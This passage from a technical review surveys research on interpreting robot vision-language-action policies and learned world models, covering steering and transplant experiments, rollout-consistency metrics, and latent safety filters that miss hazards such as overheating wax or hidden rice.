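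Changes to the wording suggest that π0.5 may not use that meaning. When told not to do a task, the model completed it in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. Replacing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where the arm ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model needs an object name to start a task but does not use the name to decide where to go. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with performance on the goal set, where the correct instruction lets the model pick one of ten goals in the same scene.

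Their own intervention shows that the instruction can matter a great deal. With the real instruction, π0.5 completed the chosen goal-set task in 139 of 150 trials. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, it succeeded in only 12. They then computed a single direction from the average difference between the real instruction and the filler, and added it to the activity in an early layer of the backbone. With the filler still in place, this raised successes to 113. A random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and another task's direction gave 2.

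Similar edits worked in four of the five models, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. In π0.5 they worked at layers 2 and 5, whereas a pilot at layers 9 and 13 failed. Someone who tested only the later layers would have wrongly concluded that the model does not use the instruction. The edits supplied a goal where there was no other instruction, so they do not show whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

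### An object or a place?

A feature that is active whenever the arm reaches for a soup can might encode the can or the spot where the can stood during training. If the can was always in the same spot, both explanations fit every recording, and suppressing the feature would not show which is correct. The objection that features merely memorise trajectories is therefore hard to answer by examining individual features.

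Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of π0.5's action expert during one task, then replaced its activity with that recording, step by step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the instructed one. Random activity of the same size had no such effect.

They repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm followed the transplanted task in all 26 trials when the transplant went in one direction and in 18 of 26 when it went in the other. It never did so without the transplant. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

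These results are weaker evidence of memorisation than they appear. The transplant replaced the activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. Little of the network remains after those layers, so the new image had almost no way to change the movement. Even a controller that locates objects well might encode the arm's upcoming path in its late layers. Without the transplant, the UR10e policy did move the arm to the displaced object.

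The size of the effect in other models also depends on how the researchers measured it. For X-VLA, 99.8% of episodes followed the transplanted task when near-ties are excluded, and 39.5% when they are included. For GR00T N1.5, the share is 57.0% when the researchers compare actions and 6.7% when they compare the gripper's velocity.

Moving objects without editing the network gives more direct evidence of reliance on position. Grant and colleagues cite results from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that shifts the objects, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 failed on all 25 random starting layouts in one consecutive range but succeeded on 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring ranges. An auditor could check a feature's name the same way, by moving the can and seeing whether the feature follows the can or stays with the place.

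More varied training data might reduce the problem. Grant and colleagues predict that transplants will have less effect on models fine-tuned on more diverse data, and they cite work by Swann and colleagues as showing this for individual features. The number of demonstrations alone seems to matter little, since using a tenth of the fine-tuning data did not change the transplant results.

### Features tied to events

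A researcher who uses a named concept such as "open" decides in advance what to look for. Jin and colleagues instead use the robot's movement to find important moments. An algorithm reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. This gives about four to seven points per trial, often near a grasp, a release or a change of direction. A second step groups similar points from different trials of a task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the trial has progressed. The events are the groups that appear in at least half of the trials.

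Each feature then gets a score for how sharply its strength spikes, rises or falls within five steps of an event. A feature with constant strength scores zero, however strong it is. The events do not depend on the features, which guards against choosing a feature first and finding an explanation for it afterwards. But the method can miss an event that leaves the gripper's path unchanged. Jin and colleagues give the example of an object slipping, which an auditor would want to find.

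They suppressed the top features one at a time throughout each trial. The table compares the results for features chosen using events, the most active features, and random features, averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Part of the model | No edit | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
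| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event scores identified features that affect the task. In the backbone of π0.5, no single feature mattered much, but suppressing 16 random features together in the first layer cut success on the goal set from 97.8% to 8.0%. In π0.5's action expert, suppressing almost any high-scoring feature made the robot fail, which shows that these features matter but doesn't show what they mean.

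Part of that collapse may occur because suppressing a feature for the whole trial can push the robot into situations it rarely meets. In a further test on a later layer of the action expert, the success rate was 16.7% when the researchers suppressed an event feature throughout, but 83.9% when they suppressed it only for about ten steps before the task would normally have ended.

Suppression tests in two models also weaken the link between a feature and its event. The researchers suppressed 30 event features, each in the task it came from and in a different task. In OpenVLA, the success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert of π0.5, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9. A feature that seems to mean "release the bowl" may therefore contribute to reaching or grasping in general.

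The second check compared the features with directions found without a sparse autoencoder, using milder edits of equal size. Editing the autoencoder's features reduced success at most slightly more than editing directions from principal component analysis, a much simpler method. In the action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the autoencoder's features, to 79.5% with directions from principal component analysis, and to 89.0% with random directions. In OpenVLA, none of the edits clearly changed success.

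Amplifying a feature can change how a robot does a task without making it fail. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher in a different task. All 50 trials succeeded. The first feature came from the random comparison group, so the event scores had not identified it.

A third feature that had also raised a bowl seems to adjust a lift already under way rather than start one, so labeling such features "lift" may be misleading. When Jin and colleagues amplified this feature while giving the robot an unrelated instruction, the robot did not lift the bowl higher. Under the same instruction, the unmodified policy put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 trials, another sign that the scene can prompt an action nobody asked for.

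### How few examples support a name

A feature can match its label perfectly by coincidence when only a few tasks test it. Grant and colleagues report that the top "interact" feature in π0.5 identified the tasks involving that concept with 100% accuracy, but only one of the ten tasks counted as "interact". Any feature that responded to something unique to that task, such as an object or the background, would have scored the same.

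A feature's name applies only to the autoencoder it came from, just as the names of DeepSym's codes apply only to one trained network. When Jin and colleagues retrained their autoencoder with different random seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two versions. Grant and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on X-VLA in LIBERO explained 99% of the variance there, but with another simulated robot it explained only 34%, and none in deeper layers.

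Interventions, which are usually said to settle what a named feature does, support a more limited conclusion than the names suggest. In the action expert of π0.5, suppressing top features reduced success by 67.0 to 88.7 percentage points with each of three separately trained autoencoders, even though the features differed. This is good evidence that the method finds activity the robot depends on. But Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. They also warn against assuming that a robot policy contains cleanly separated features at all, since a robot can succeed without a general understanding of its task.

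A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that suppressing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. They take this to mean that several features carry the same concept, so the others compensate for the suppressed one. It could also mean that some features are mislabeled.

### When the reconstruction breaks the action

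Even an accurate reconstruction can leave out something the robot needs. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in the activity, but the robot failed every task when they replaced the activity with this reconstruction. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 values for each of its seven codes, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the mistakes accumulate. The arm typically stopped moving, and because the scene then stayed the same, it did not start again. π0.5, which produces continuous actions, was more robust, with a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested.

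Continuous actions don't always prevent the problem. Grant and colleagues trained one type of autoencoder on the average of the activity at all 50 action positions. Its reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance, but using them cut π0.5's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

The formula for suppressing a feature avoids most of this damage because it changes only that feature and leaves the rest of the activity in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This makes interventions safer to interpret, but the list of features still lacks the missing information. When Jin and colleagues predicted whether trials would succeed in one set of OpenVLA tasks, their accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 97.6% using the original activity but only 79.4%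 using the autoencoder's features. A kitchen robot's network may encode that a pan is hot even if an auditor finds no feature for it. Training a probe on the original activity would be a better way to check.

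## Does the learned state change as the world does?

A probe shows what the learned state contains at one moment, but a robot that plans ahead also needs to predict correctly how its actions will change that state. To test this, an auditor can have the robot encode its current situation and use the world model to predict the learned state after an action. The robot then takes that action and encodes its new sensor readings. If the predicted and encoded states differ, the prediction is wrong, even if a probe can decode a lot of information from it.

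### When is a world model faithful?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let r(x) = φ(h(x)) be the learned state for a physical situation x. Let T(x, a) be the situation that follows action a, and F(s, a) the next learned state that the world model predicts. The model is *faithful* if

F(r(x), a) = r(T(x, a)) for every situation x and action a, and

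r(x₁) = r(x₂) only when x₁ = x₂

The first line is the agreement condition, which requires both routes to end at the same state. Under the second, no two situations can share a state, so every fibre contains a single situation.

A faithful model can use unfamiliar variables. The network, for example, stored the pendulum's angle of 0.2 and velocity of 0.6 as their sum, 0.8, and their difference, −0.4. If a push changes the angle to 0.3 and leaves the velocity at 0.6, the model has to predict a sum of 0.9 and a difference of −0.3, but it doesn't have to represent the angle separately.

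Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure agreement with *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). The world model encodes the start of a recorded episode, then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions, using each prediction as the input to the next. If ŝ is the predicted state at step H, s the state encoded from what the sensors really delivered, and s̄ the average of s over all episodes, then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ ‖s − ŝ‖² / Σ ‖s − s̄‖²

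where the sums run over the episodes. This is the R² used for probes, written as a percentage. The calculation needs only observations and actions, which means an auditor can use it on a real robot whose true state nobody knows.

A high score can still be meaningless, because a fully collapsed encoder trivially satisfies the agreement condition, as Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) note in *world2vec*. A partly collapsed encoder is harder to detect. If the floor has a different colour in each episode and the encoder records only that colour, its LRC is 100%, because the colour never changes during an episode, but the learned state contains no information about the robot. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to check whether the learned state still contains the physical state. The probes can support the no-merging condition but can't prove that it holds.

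The score also pools all the numbers in the state. If a quantity accounts for 1% of the state's variance, a model that always guesses its average can still score 99%.

### Three deliberate faults

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider damaged a working controller in three ways to see which measures detect which failures. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves along a rail to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The controller planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model. At each decision it simulated 50 random action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one, and observed the cart again. The researchers added noise either to the simulator's predictions or to the encoder's output, at 15 levels from none to severe.

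| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Reward | LRC at 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy predictions, state in familiar variables | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | falls | falls |
| Noisy predictions, state scrambled but recoverable | poor even without noise | stays at 1 | falls | falls |
| Noisy encoder, exact predictions | stays high | stays high | can stay high | collapses |

Probes miss the noisy predictions because they test only the encoded state, which is intact. With the scrambled state, a linear probe also indicates a fault before there is one. Reward can miss the noisy encoder because the controller observes the cart again after every action. Small errors in the starting state grow over 30 predicted steps, but the controller can correct course before they matter.

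Whether the low LRC in that last case is a useful warning depends on how the robot uses its predictions. A controller that takes a new observation at every step may work well despite the low LRC, but one that has to decide now whether an arm can stop before it reaches someone needs an accurate longer prediction.

### High rewards from poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three learned world models: DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 predicts reward and future learned states without reconstructing images. DreamerV3 also learns from reward, but LeWorldModel does not. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swing a pendulum upright) and Reacher (bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target). They trained each model with four random seeds per task, both from camera images and from the simulator's true state. For the test, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 random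 actions in each task.

The models trained on images often predicted poorly even a few steps ahead, yet DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards. Schmidt and colleagues, from the same laboratory, give figures for these models and for their own model, world2vec, which they trained to predict many steps ahead. The LRC values are for predictions one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

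| Model | LRC | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 has the best Pendulum reward with an LRC of only 15.5%, while world2vec predicts far better but still fails at CartPole. The comparison is imperfect because world2vec plans towards an image of the goal, while the two reward-trained models use controllers that learned from reward. World2vec's training also reduces almost the same error that LRC measures, so its high score is less surprising than its rewards. To guard against collapse, Schmidt and colleagues had each model pick the true future state out of a set that also contained 512 wrong ones. World2vec picked correctly 70.7% of the time, DreamerV3 52.7% and TD-MPC2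 12.1%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that reward training permits shortcuts that work for one task, or that the policy and value networks make up for the world model's errors. (A value network estimates how much reward will follow from a state.) LeWorldModel has no such networks, so it depends on its predictions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 gathered their own training data while learning the task, so they may also have scored low because random test actions led to situations they had rarely met. An auditor would still want to know about such errors, since a robot can also end up in an unfamiliar situation when someone bumps into it.

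Velocity caused much of the trouble. Probes recovered positions with 0% to 7% of a shuffled control's error in most conditions, but velocities with 3% to 22%. Models given the true state did much better on velocity than models given images. When the researchers supplied the true velocities to image-based models on CartPole, velocity probe errors fell to between 1% and 2% for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. DreamerV3 did not benefit. The paper says the change had no effect, although DreamerV3's LRC after ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%.

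Better predictions did not reliably bring better control. On CartPole, with one image and the true velocity as inputs, TD-MPC2's LRC was 79.5% after ten steps and 5.0% after 30, but its reward was 865. With the same inputs, LeWorldModel's LRC was 99.3% and 94.4%, but its reward was 195. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so LeWorldModel's good short-term predictions were not enough to plan the whole movement.

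LeWorldModel had problems besides velocity. In another test, it received all five numbers of the true CartPole state, scrambled by a fixed network in a way that a perfect encoder could undo. It solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two. The probe's error for position was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, and an auditor would probably have accepted either figure.

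In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether TD-MPC2 was only replaying trajectories it had seen. They trained 35 models on a pendulum, in seven configurations, and compared them with a program that looked up the most similar recorded moment. After ten steps, the trained models did better than the program in all seven configurations, significantly in six. After 25 steps, none did significantly better than predicting no movement.

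The researchers then changed part of the learned state and compared the model's predicted response with a simulator's. After ten steps, the average relative errors ranged from 1.29 to 1.61, worse than the error of 1 that a model would get by predicting no response. TD-MPC2 apparently reproduces ordinary swings better than it predicts the effect of a change. But the study is small and translates the learned state with a linear map, so it could have missed dynamics that the model stores in another form.

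Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that high reward doesn't show that a model has learned its environment's dynamics. They present their results as counterexamples and do not claim that every world model fails this way. In their abstract, however, they go further and state that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That is hard to reconcile with the version of LeWorldModel that received the true CartPole state, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and a reward of 757. The tasks are deterministic and simple, with no objects to grasp or lose sight of. Although failure on them is a bad sign for harder tasks, success would not show that a model can predict a spill.

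### Does a state have to keep everything?

An encoder that gives the same state to red and blue cubes that are otherwise identical breaks the no-merging condition, even if colour never affects how a cube moves when pushed. Many researchers would call that merge good design. Such an encoder is a *state abstraction*, which is any rule that groups situations so that an agent can treat each group as one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

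An *MDP homomorphism* is an abstraction that keeps the agreement condition and preserves rewards, but permits merging. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) *Bisimulation* is a similar requirement for pairs, under which two situations are equivalent if every action brings the same reward from both and leads to equivalent situations with the same probabilities. The two cubes meet this requirement when the reward depends only on where they end up.

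*Value equivalence* is a weaker requirement, which two world models meet if they give the same estimates of future reward, even if they predict different events. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, any cell three steps from the goal has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. A model that confuses two such cells in different corridors therefore still gets every value right. Similarly, the world model in MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards, values and moves without having to reproduce the board or screen.

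Whether such a merge is safe depends on what the reward measures. If one corridor has a wet floor, the values will distinguish it from the other if the robot loses reward whenever it falls, but not if falling has no effect on reward. Bisimulation has the same limit, since it lets the encoder merge the leaking cube with the dry one unless leaks affect the reward. The argument for dropping what the task doesn't need therefore holds only if somebody has included every relevant danger in the task.

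The danger of a prediction error depends partly on how long the robot relies on the prediction. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and its model underestimates the speed by 20%, the predicted position is 2 centimetres off after a tenth of a second and 20 centimetres off after a second. The robot can use a new camera image to correct the small error before it grows.

A value-based agent is less likely to confuse situations when it has more goals, because two cells that are equally far from one goal are usually at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with enough suitable goals, an agent's values uniquely determine the environment's dynamics. They recover those dynamics by searching for a world model under which the agent's values are consistent with one another. In Reacher, four goals were enough to recover an accurate model. These goals concerned only position,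 but a new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model was close to optimal at reaching specified velocities. A value network can therefore encode information about the dynamics that a test of explicit predictions, such as LRC, doesn't measure.

### What a sufficiently general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the broader claim that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy, whatever its design or training. They extract the model by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose a bottle topples in 30% of pushes. The agent can commit to pushing it 20 times with at most k topples, or with more than k, and its first action shows which it has chosen. As k increases, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around six, and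 dividing that number by 20 gives the probability of a topple, about 30%.

Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate taken from the policy. If the agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.3, the error is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent need not learn rare transitions, which include many accidents.

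The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible events such as smashing the bottle. The agent's policy must be deterministic and meet the success bound on every goal of the given complexity, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the extraction still worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

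DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each learned a single task in the experiments above, so their poor predictions do not contradict the theorem. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. They caution that the theorem shows the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do not see everything. This requires goals to be stated in terms of the world's true states. If the goals refer only to observations, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For example, a robot can perfectly achieve the goal "make the pan look clean" without distinguishing a hot pan from a cold one that looks the same.

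*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that success on all goals is generically unattainable in a sufficiently large world, so a realistic agent needs to model only the transitions that matter for the tasks it does well. If so, an agent's competence at some tasks gives an auditor only weak evidence of how well it models transitions those tasks rarely involve.

### Contact and hidden objects

Average prediction error can hide failures in brief events. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses simulated data in which objects are in contact in fewer than 2% of frames, so a model could predict those frames badly with little effect on its overall score. Liu and Chen therefore examined collisions and hidden objects separately from free motion, with 300 sequences of each kind. They trained three types of network, with three seeds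 each, to predict the next eight frames from the first eight.

All nine networks predicted better than a constant-velocity rule, and a probe identified the kind of event perfectly from the learned state. To test whether the networks used this information, Liu and Chen found the direction in the state that best indicated contact, removed it, and measured the prediction error during contact. The error rose by 0.00317 on average, compared with about 0.00135 when they removed a random direction of matched size. The effect was positive in all nine networks.

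The result was less clear for hidden objects. Removing the direction associated with *object permanence*, the continued existence of things out of sight, raised the error by 0.00711, but removing a matched random direction raised it by about 0.00845. The networks were sensitive to changes in their state while an object was hidden, but the test did not show that this direction was special. Without the random comparison, an auditor would have concluded that it was, because removing it raised the error more than twice as much as removing the contact direction did.

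These networks received object positions instead of images and took no actions, so the results may not apply to a robot that pushes things while watching through a camera. The eight predicted frames also ended before any hidden object came back into view, so the experiment did not test whether the networks would have predicted its return.

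## What happens when a dangerous difference is missing from the learned state?

A robot can cause an accident even when its world model predicts every learned state correctly, if the danger depends on something the state leaves out. For example, two pans of wax can look the same to a camera when one is warm and the other is about to overheat. If the encoder gives them the same learned state, every component that reads that state has to treat them alike, including the one meant to keep the robot safe.

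### How a latent safety filter works

That component is often a *latent safety filter*, which overrides the robot's action when the learned state predicts a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The designers label recorded moments as safe or unsafe and train a classifier on them. The classifier outputs a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when it classifies the learned state s as a failure.

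The filter also has to catch failures that haven't happened yet but will soon be unavoidable. For this it uses a value

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(F(s, a)) }

where F(s, a) is again the world model's predicted next state. V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it takes the safest possible actions from now on, so a negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure. Training on the world model's predictions produces both this value and a fallback policy, which chooses the safest actions.

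When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state s′. If V(s′) is above a small threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose ε is 0.3 and an arm is holding a pan over a hot plate. If holding the pan there another moment would lower the margin to 0.4, and lifting it then would raise the margin again, V(s′) is 0.4 and the arm may keep holding. A moment later, holding would lower the margin to 0.2, so the fallback policy lifts the pan.

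The margin, the predicted future and the fallback action all come from the learned state. If the state has no information about heat, the filter can't protect the wax, however accurately it computes the formula.

### An unknown value and a missing variable

Engineers have long dealt with values they can't measure. A Kalman filter that tracks the wax's temperature still has an entry for temperature after its thermometer fails. Its estimate might go from 65 ± 1 degrees to 68 ± 6 degrees. A cautious controller would then lift the pan because the wax could be at 74 degrees.

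This works because someone decided in advance that temperature matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, point out that learned states are not guaranteed to represent the variables on which safety depends. If the state leaves out temperature, there is no temperature estimate whose uncertainty could widen and make the controller more cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a state that is sufficient for a task from one that is sufficient for safety. A state can easily be sufficient only for the task, as when it records where a pan is, which is all a robot needs to hold it still, but not how hot it is.

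Kim and colleagues describe two ways a state can fall short. In an *estimation gap*, the state doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the situation is safe now. In a *prediction gap*, a failure can be detected from the state once it has happened, but the world model can't reliably forecast it from the state beforehand.

### The pan of wax

To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hot plate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax's average temperature passed 72 degrees Celsius (an earlier version of the paper gives 77). A person controlled the arm for 180 training runs while a colour camera and an infrared camera recorded. A program then used the infrared images to label failures. The researchers trained one world model and filter on the colour images alone and a second pair on both kinds of image.

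In the test, the ordinary policy held the pan in place, so any lifting had to come from the filter. The filter with the infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

The camera-only filter's main fault was that its fallback policy usually left the pan on the plate after taking over. On average, it took over when the wax had a brightness of 0.587 in the infrared image, well below the failure level of 0.75, although the timing varied a lot. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without its safety policy learning how. An auditor who checked only whether the filter intervened in time would miss this fault.

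The safety labels didn't solve the problem either, because colour images show when wax has visibly melted but contain little information about how hot it is. Training passed the classifier's error back through the whole world model, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever helps to predict failure, but the encoder can only keep information that the images contain.

A simulated vehicle shows how a fallback policy can end up choosing the dangerous action. The vehicle may cross a hot plate but burns if it gets too hot, and the burn appears in its colour images only after it has left the plate. Kim and colleagues started the vehicle on the plate, cool and at rest. A filter given both colour and infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it overheated, while a filter given only colour images kept it there.

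Under the formula for V, only leaving the plate could lower the margin, because the camera-only classifier could not recognise a failure until the images showed a burnt vehicle off the plate. The filter selected the action with the higher value, so it kept the vehicle on the plate, where it went on heating up without the failure appearing in the images. An auditor who watched only the filter's margin would not have detected the problem.

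### The opaque bottle

In the test of the prediction gap, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that either contained rice or was empty. A camera can show spilled grains on the table but not what is inside the bottle. A touch sensor in the gripper gives some indication of whether the bottle is full. Before each movement, the world model predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill in each predicted frame. If any of these probabilities reached a threshold, the arm stayed still.

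Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt a filled bottle 50 times without interference, then checked the failure probabilities predicted for the action sequences that caused the spills. The camera-only model predicted a probability below 0.2 for over half of these sequences, while the model with touch did so for only one.

Uncertainty about the contents does not by itself explain such low probabilities. If half of all similar tilts in the training data had spilled rice, a camera-only model should have given each new tilt a spill probability of about 0.5. Kim and colleagues describe the model's predictions as miscalibrated and too optimistic.

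An overall score would have hidden the difference between the models. On a broader set of recorded action sequences, the camera-only model classified 98.2% of outcomes correctly and the model with touch 98.5%. When the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four, but judging from the scores, they disagreed in only about 1% of cases.

### Measuring what a sensor reveals about danger

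Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic that estimates how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about a safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". This is their *mutual information*:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the same measure of uncertainty that Griffith and colleagues used for containers, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. Dividing H(Y) − H(Y | X) by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation provides no information about safety, to 1, when it fully determines the safety label.

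Accuracy can be high even when this score is 0. If 85 of 100 frames are safe, a classifier that ignores the image and always answers "safe" is right 85% of the time. The label's entropy is about 0.61 bits whether or not we know the classifier's answer, so the answer gives zero information about the label.

Now suppose a better image separates the frames into a group of 70, all safe, and a group of 30, half of them unsafe. The best possible accuracy is still 85%, because any answer for the second group is wrong half the time. But the remaining uncertainty has fallen to 0.30 bits, since only 30% of frames are still in doubt, and the normalised score is about 0.51. A filter could use this image to apply caution only to the 30 doubtful frames.

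To estimate the score, Kim and colleagues froze the world model's image encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the probability that a frame was unsafe. They adjusted these probabilities on separate data and used the probe's cross-entropy (its average error in bits) in place of H(Y | X). An imperfect probe increases this error, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true information.

| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Normalised information |
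|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.870 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.853 |
| Vehicle, colour camera | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| Vehicle, infrared camera | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Vehicle, both | 0.981 | 0.903 |

An auditor might conclude from an accuracy of 0.870 that a colour camera is nearly good enough for the wax, but not from a score of 0.221. Balanced accuracy is a simpler correction. It averages the accuracies for safe and unsafe frames, so a classifier that always answers "safe" gets 50%. On the vehicle, it was 0.738 for the colour camera and 0.966 for the infrared one, so it also shows the problem, though less starkly.

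The wax results rest on only 40 new recordings, of which Kim and colleagues used 32 to train the probe, four to adjust it and four to compute the score. The probe also uses the encoder's output for the image, before the world model combines it with memory. A robot might remember how long the pan has been over the plate, but the score would not reflect that.

### Extra sensors during training

One remedy is to train with a sensor that the robot won't have later. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With this model's filter running on the colour camera alone, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

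Yet this model's normalised information was only 0.15, no better than that of the original camera-only model. An auditor who relied on this diagnostic would have rejected a filter that worked every time. A longer test, which compared the model's predictions of future safety with what happened, was more informative. The model scored 0.943 on F₁, a standard measure where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.986 of the model that received infrared images. It had apparently learned that lifting a pan reduces the risk, even though it couldn't tell how hot a given pan was.

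The filter was less precise without an infrared camera. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.522, compared with 0.695 with the camera, and at much more variable temperatures, so it often lifted the pan well before it needed to. The trials probably understate this problem, because the ordinary policy never lifted the pan and every trial therefore eventually required a lift. A fallback policy that lifted every pan, hot or cold, would also have scored 100%.

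*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) also uses extra information during training for robots that can't observe everything, and reports large gains over existing safe reinforcement learning methods. This approach depends on the ordinary sensors carrying some clue that the extra information helps the model interpret.

### Calibrated caution

Another remedy is to make the filter more cautious without changing the learned state. For the rice task, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from examples of past failures. They ranked the 50 recorded spills by the model's predicted failure probability and set the threshold at the sixth lowest. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its predicted probability has at most a 6 in 51 chance of falling below the threshold, just under the 12% target.

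The method produced a threshold of 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, which underestimated risk so much that its filter had to stop any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more. With a filled bottle, both filters let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours and the camera-only filter allowed 9. The camera-only filter had become safer mainly by stopping almost every pour, since it let through 14% of the dangerous pours and 18% of the harmless ones.

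*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much needless caution a learned state forces on a filter. It sorts recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar learned states. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to stop the hazard. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard, which is also the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse while still stopping every recorded hazard.

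They tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block sits in a different place in each episode. The camera can see the block, so if the dangerous difference is missing from the learned state, it was lost in the encoder. The researchers compared the world model's own state, a state trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated the filter for each to accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

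| State the filter reads | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

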